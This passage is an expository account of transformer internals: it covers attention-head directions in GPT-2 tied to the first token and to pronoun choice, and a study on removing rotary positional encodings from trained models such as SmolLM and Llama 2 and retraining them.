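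One of the directions examined, the top singular direction of head 6 in the tenth layer, does depend on the start of the text. It responds 20 to 25 times as strongly to the first token as to later ones. Other heads have similar directions, whatever the task. The first token's extreme values may be the cause.

Changing a single number along one of the "he" or "she" directions reversed the model's choice of pronoun every time, so an individual direction can control a prediction. Ahmad and colleagues caution that their masks don't fully separate directions that cause an output from those that only correlate with it. They tested only GPT-2 small, on short, standard prompts.

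### Removing encodings from trained models

In a rotary model, which has no P to delete, one can instead switch off the rotation of queries and keys. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) did this to a trained model, then trained it a little further at its original text length.

The first tests used models with half a billion parameters. One was trained on 14 billion tokens with rotary encoding and then 2 billion without it, and it ended with the same perplexity as a model that kept the encoding for all 16 billion. It also did better than a model that never had a positional encoding. After the encoding was removed from SmolLM, a 360-million-parameter model trained on 600 billion tokens, training on fewer than 5 billion more tokens restored over 95% of its performance on standard benchmarks. The method also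 worked on SmolLM-1.7B and Llama 2 7B with 20 billion tokens of retraining, and it improved their results on texts longer than those in training.

Trained language models can therefore adapt to losing their explicit positional signal with a small fraction of the original training compute. Their MLPs never received that signal directly, but removing it changes what attention writes to the residual stream, and the short retraining may adjust the MLPs to the new input. Freezing the MLP weights during retraining would test this. If the model recovered equally well, the MLP weights it learned with rotary encoding would also work without it.

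Removing the encoding doesn't remove all position information, because the causal mask remains, but the MLPs can then receive this information only when the tokens in a text differ. Gelberg and colleagues prove that a model without encodings gives the same output at every position if all the tokens are identical. Each head averages copies of one vector, so each MLP receives the same input at every position. The repeated-token prompts that reveal positional vectors in GPT-2 would therefore reveal none in such a model.
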